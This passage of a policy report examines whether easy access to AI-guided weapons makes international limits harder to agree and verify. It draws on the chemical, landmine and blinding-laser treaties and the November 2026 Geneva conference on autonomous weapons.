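Five of the seven cases are American and none is Chinese. American officials cite China more than any other country as a reason to hurry, but there is no public record of a Chinese AI weapon failing in combat, or of a Chinese commander refusing to use one.

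## Does easy access make agreed limits harder to reach?

War was the most common reason for haste in the cases so far, so a limit on AI weapons would matter most if it held while a government was at war or expected to be soon. Easy access makes a limit more urgent because more actors could build the weapons without one, but it may also make the limit harder to enforce, since more actors could cheat.

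### The case for limits, and the case against

Advocates of limits say governments should agree on them before the weapons spread. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) reports a warning from Cordula Droege, a legal director at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that if AI weapons stay unregulated, it will be much harder to bring them under control later. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, calls for new law before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice". An army that already has factories, trained units and specialist officers for a weapon has more to lose from a ban than one that has yet to adopt it.

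Few of these advocates want to ban every autonomous weapon. Droege wants a treaty that sets red lines, above all against machines that target people. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, would also prohibit systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A well-understood system that shoots down missiles could stay legal under both proposals.

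Critics reply that a ban restrains only the states that obey it. Simpson agrees that the world would be better without autonomous weapons, but says the same is true of war, and that it still isn't wrong for a country to prepare for one. He thinks a country should give up the weapons only if its rivals do too. He finds it plausible that rivals would give up advanced weapons with few makers and visible test programmes, but "deeply implausible" that they would give up cheap ones that people could build in a basement. He still favours serious work on arms control.

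Simpson makes an exception for weapons that are wrong in themselves, such as dum-dum bullets, which cause needless suffering. If it is always wrong to let a machine choose which person to kill, a country should refuse to do it even if its enemies do. If it is wrong only because machines make too many mistakes, the case for a ban weakens as the machines improve, and rivals' compliance matters much more.

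### Why it is hard to check

Inspectors would struggle to classify a drone because the same hardware can be remotely piloted or autonomous, depending on its software. Outsiders struggle to classify the Lancet for the same reason.

Suppose a treaty bans autonomous drones that target people, and a state secretly installs the banned software on 500 of its 10,000 drones. If inspectors could read the software on 60 drones chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one violation would be about 95 percent:

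1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

So inspectors would not need to examine many drones, but the state could remove the software before the visit and put it back afterwards. At five minutes per drone, 100 technicians could reinstall it on all 10,000 in a little over eight hours.

Few armies would let foreign inspectors read the code anyway, because someone who knows how a drone recognises a tank could more easily deceive the drone.

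Wreckage can help prove a violation, as the V2U drones without modems suggest. But it rarely proves compliance, because a drone with a modem may still have chosen its own target. Records of how each weapon selected its target would help investigators, but the army that owns the records could alter them, and a one-way drone destroys its records along with itself unless it transmits them first.

Large swarms are harder to hide, but satellite images of an exercise would show how many drones took part, not whether a person chose their targets.

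### Three earlier bans

Verification matters less if states gain little by cheating. Chemical weapons, anti-personnel landmines and blinding lasers are much easier to make than nuclear weapons, and most states have agreed to ban them.

| Weapon | What the treaty bans | Some states outside it | Inspections | How well it has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | Yes, including of civilian chemical plants | Well, with serious violations |
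| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use | United States, Russia, China, India | Mostly reports by the members themselves | Well among members until 2025, when several began to leave |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently | Iran, North Korea | None | Very well, with no confirmed use in war by a member |

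A determined armed group can make chemical weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Almost every state has nevertheless joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators later found that its forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine.

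Limited military usefulness explains much of this record. Gas drifts with the wind, and trained soldiers can protect themselves with masks and suits, so modern armies lost fairly little by giving it up. Syria mostly used gas against people without that protection. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of tonnes of it throughout the Cold War, so they must have seen some value in it, if only as a deterrent. Inspections and moral revulsion probably also helped.

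The chemical treaty also shows that states can limit a technology with civilian uses. It defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose, so a waterworks can use chlorine legally even though the treaty bans chlorine bombs. However, investigators can find traces of chlorine after an attack, while a drone strike may leave no trace of who or what selected the target.

The landmine treaty is the clearest test of whether a weapon's usefulness or its accessibility matters more to agreed limits. Landmines cost only a few dollars each, yet more than 160 states gave them up, although several major military powers never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia reconsidered. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025 and left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Mines had been just as cheap and easy to make ten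 years earlier, but these governments now thought they might need them more.

Ukraine said in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the treaty. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a state that withdraws during a war remains bound until the war ends. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, so a greater military need does not always make a government leave.

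These withdrawals support the critics, since Russia never joined the treaty and its neighbours did not want to be the only ones without mines. But a limit can do a lot of good before it fails, as this treaty did by keeping most states from making or trading mines for about 25 years.

The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for advocates of limits. States banned these weapons before any army had used them widely, although a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. The ban has held even though the treaty has no inspectors and lasers that can damage eyes have since become cheap and common. This is probably partly because an army can shoot enemy soldiers instead of blinding them. The ban is also narrow and leaves armies free to use lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs.

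Usefulness therefore explains the three outcomes better than access does, though three cases are too few to prove it. AI-guided drones seem closer to landmines than to blinding lasers, because armies in a major war already depend on them. Access matters more for armed groups, which don't sign treaties and still make their own mines.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The UN-hosted talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states banned blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement. They held their five-yearly review conference from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November.

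The conference had to decide whether to start negotiating new rules and whether to make them legally binding. Most of the proposals below come from *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail.

| Proposal | Time allowed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots | One year | Binding |
| The conference's chair | Two years | Binding |
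| Britain, France and Germany | Not reported | Left open |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding |
| **Agreed outcome** | **Two years** | **Left open** |

A group of government experts will develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed on "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The outcome is closest to the European proposal. The United States avoided committing to binding rules but got a much shorter timetable than it wanted.

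Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Brazil and six other countries had proposed treaty negotiations, and Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

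Estimates of support for a binding treaty vary because they count different things. Stop Killer Robots lists 130 countries in favour, while Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 wanted binding rules within a fairly short time. NPR counted at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. NPR's count included France and Germany, even though both had backed the proposal that left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

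The UN General Assembly has many more members than the convention, so its votes show where more states stand. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, 3 opposed it and 15 abstained (Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024)). In November 2025, an Assembly committee approved another by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. That text warned of an arms race and of the weapons spreading to "non-State actors", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC said that 163 states backed a call for negotiations in October 2026. Support has been broad throughout, but it hasn't grown much, and the main opponents remain opposed.

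The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The ICRC says this law does not deal adequately with the particular risks of autonomous weapons. Russia also held up the opening day by demanding that observers, including the European Union, speak only at the end, a demand no other state backed.

In public, the opponents make a legal argument rather than one about home-built weapons or cheating. All three have advanced weapons programmes and recent experience of war, so their opposition probably stems more from the weapons' usefulness than from easy access. They may still worry privately that rivals would cheat.

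Supporters could negotiate a treaty in another forum that does not require consensus, as states did with landmines. This could be faster and discourage exports, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join.

### China and Ukraine

China supports banning some autonomous weapons, but possibly very few. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks backed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as having five features: they are lethal, they act without human control throughout their task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a drone with an off switch would be allowed, and the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy.

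China abstained in the 2023 UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, while Russia and India voted against, according to Computer Weekly. An abstention is weak evidence of what China would accept, but its working paper suggests it would prefer a narrow treaty to one that limits its drone programmes.

Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. He has since discussed Ukraine's tests of drones that choose their own targets. His statements show what Ukraine is willing to develop but are not a formal position on a treaty. Ukraine's decision on landmines suggests it would be reluctant to accept a limit that Russia ignored.

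### Would narrower measures reduce the pressure?

According to Rodriguez, Paul Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic because militaries have strong reasons to want the weapons. Narrower measures might be easier to agree on, but some would do more to reduce the harm from early fielding than to reduce the pressure to field early.

Shared testing standards would help allies most. If five allies each ran 300 trials of the same drone without a dangerous failure, each could rule out a failure rate above about 1 percent. If they ran the trials under similar conditions and pooled all 1,500, they could rule out a rate above about 0.2 percent without more flights. Testing would then delay each of them less, and officials would have less reason to skip it. Rivals would benefit less, because a published standard doesn't prove that the other side follows it.

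Agreements on incidents have a precedent in the 1972 deal between the United States and the Soviet Union on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other. A modern version could require autonomous boats to keep their distance from foreign ships and give both navies a way to report a malfunction. It would make an accident less likely to start a war, but it might make a government feel safer sending out poorly tested boats. Such agreements work best in peacetime, because no authority can halt a battle the way regulators can halt trading on a stock exchange.

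The US-China AI channel announced in September 2026 could serve a similar purpose if it covers military systems. A government that can ask about a stray drone has less reason to assume hostile intent. The channel would not itself limit any weapon, but it could reduce the pressure to field weapons early if the two sides used it to correct exaggerated fears about each other's programmes. Each side would have to reveal something true about its own programme and believe what the other revealed.

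A limit on autonomous weapons that target people would let states keep the automatic defences they need most, such as missile interceptors. But Simpson argues that an army may need its own swarm to stop an enemy's, and that it matters little whether the software looks for machines or people. The wording would also be hard to agree on. Türk wants to cover weapons that target people "by design or in practice". If that phrase includes attacks on every vehicle with a driver, the limit would rule out much of what Russia and Ukraine want from autonomy. If it doesn't, an army could attack a bus and say it was aiming at the vehicle.

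Such a limit would only reduce the pressure to rush if armies trusted their enemies to obey it. It would mainly benefit civilians, since it would rule out some of the weapons for which a mistake is most likely to kill them.

Controls on components would probably slow the great powers least, because they can make what they need or, like Russia with its Nvidia modules, buy it through resellers. In the race model, controls would help only if they stopped a state from catching up with the leader. They could still raise the cost of large-scale production for a smaller state. For militias, limits on selling or giving away finished weapons look more promising, because inspectors can recognise a crate of loitering munitions more easily than a shipment of small computers.
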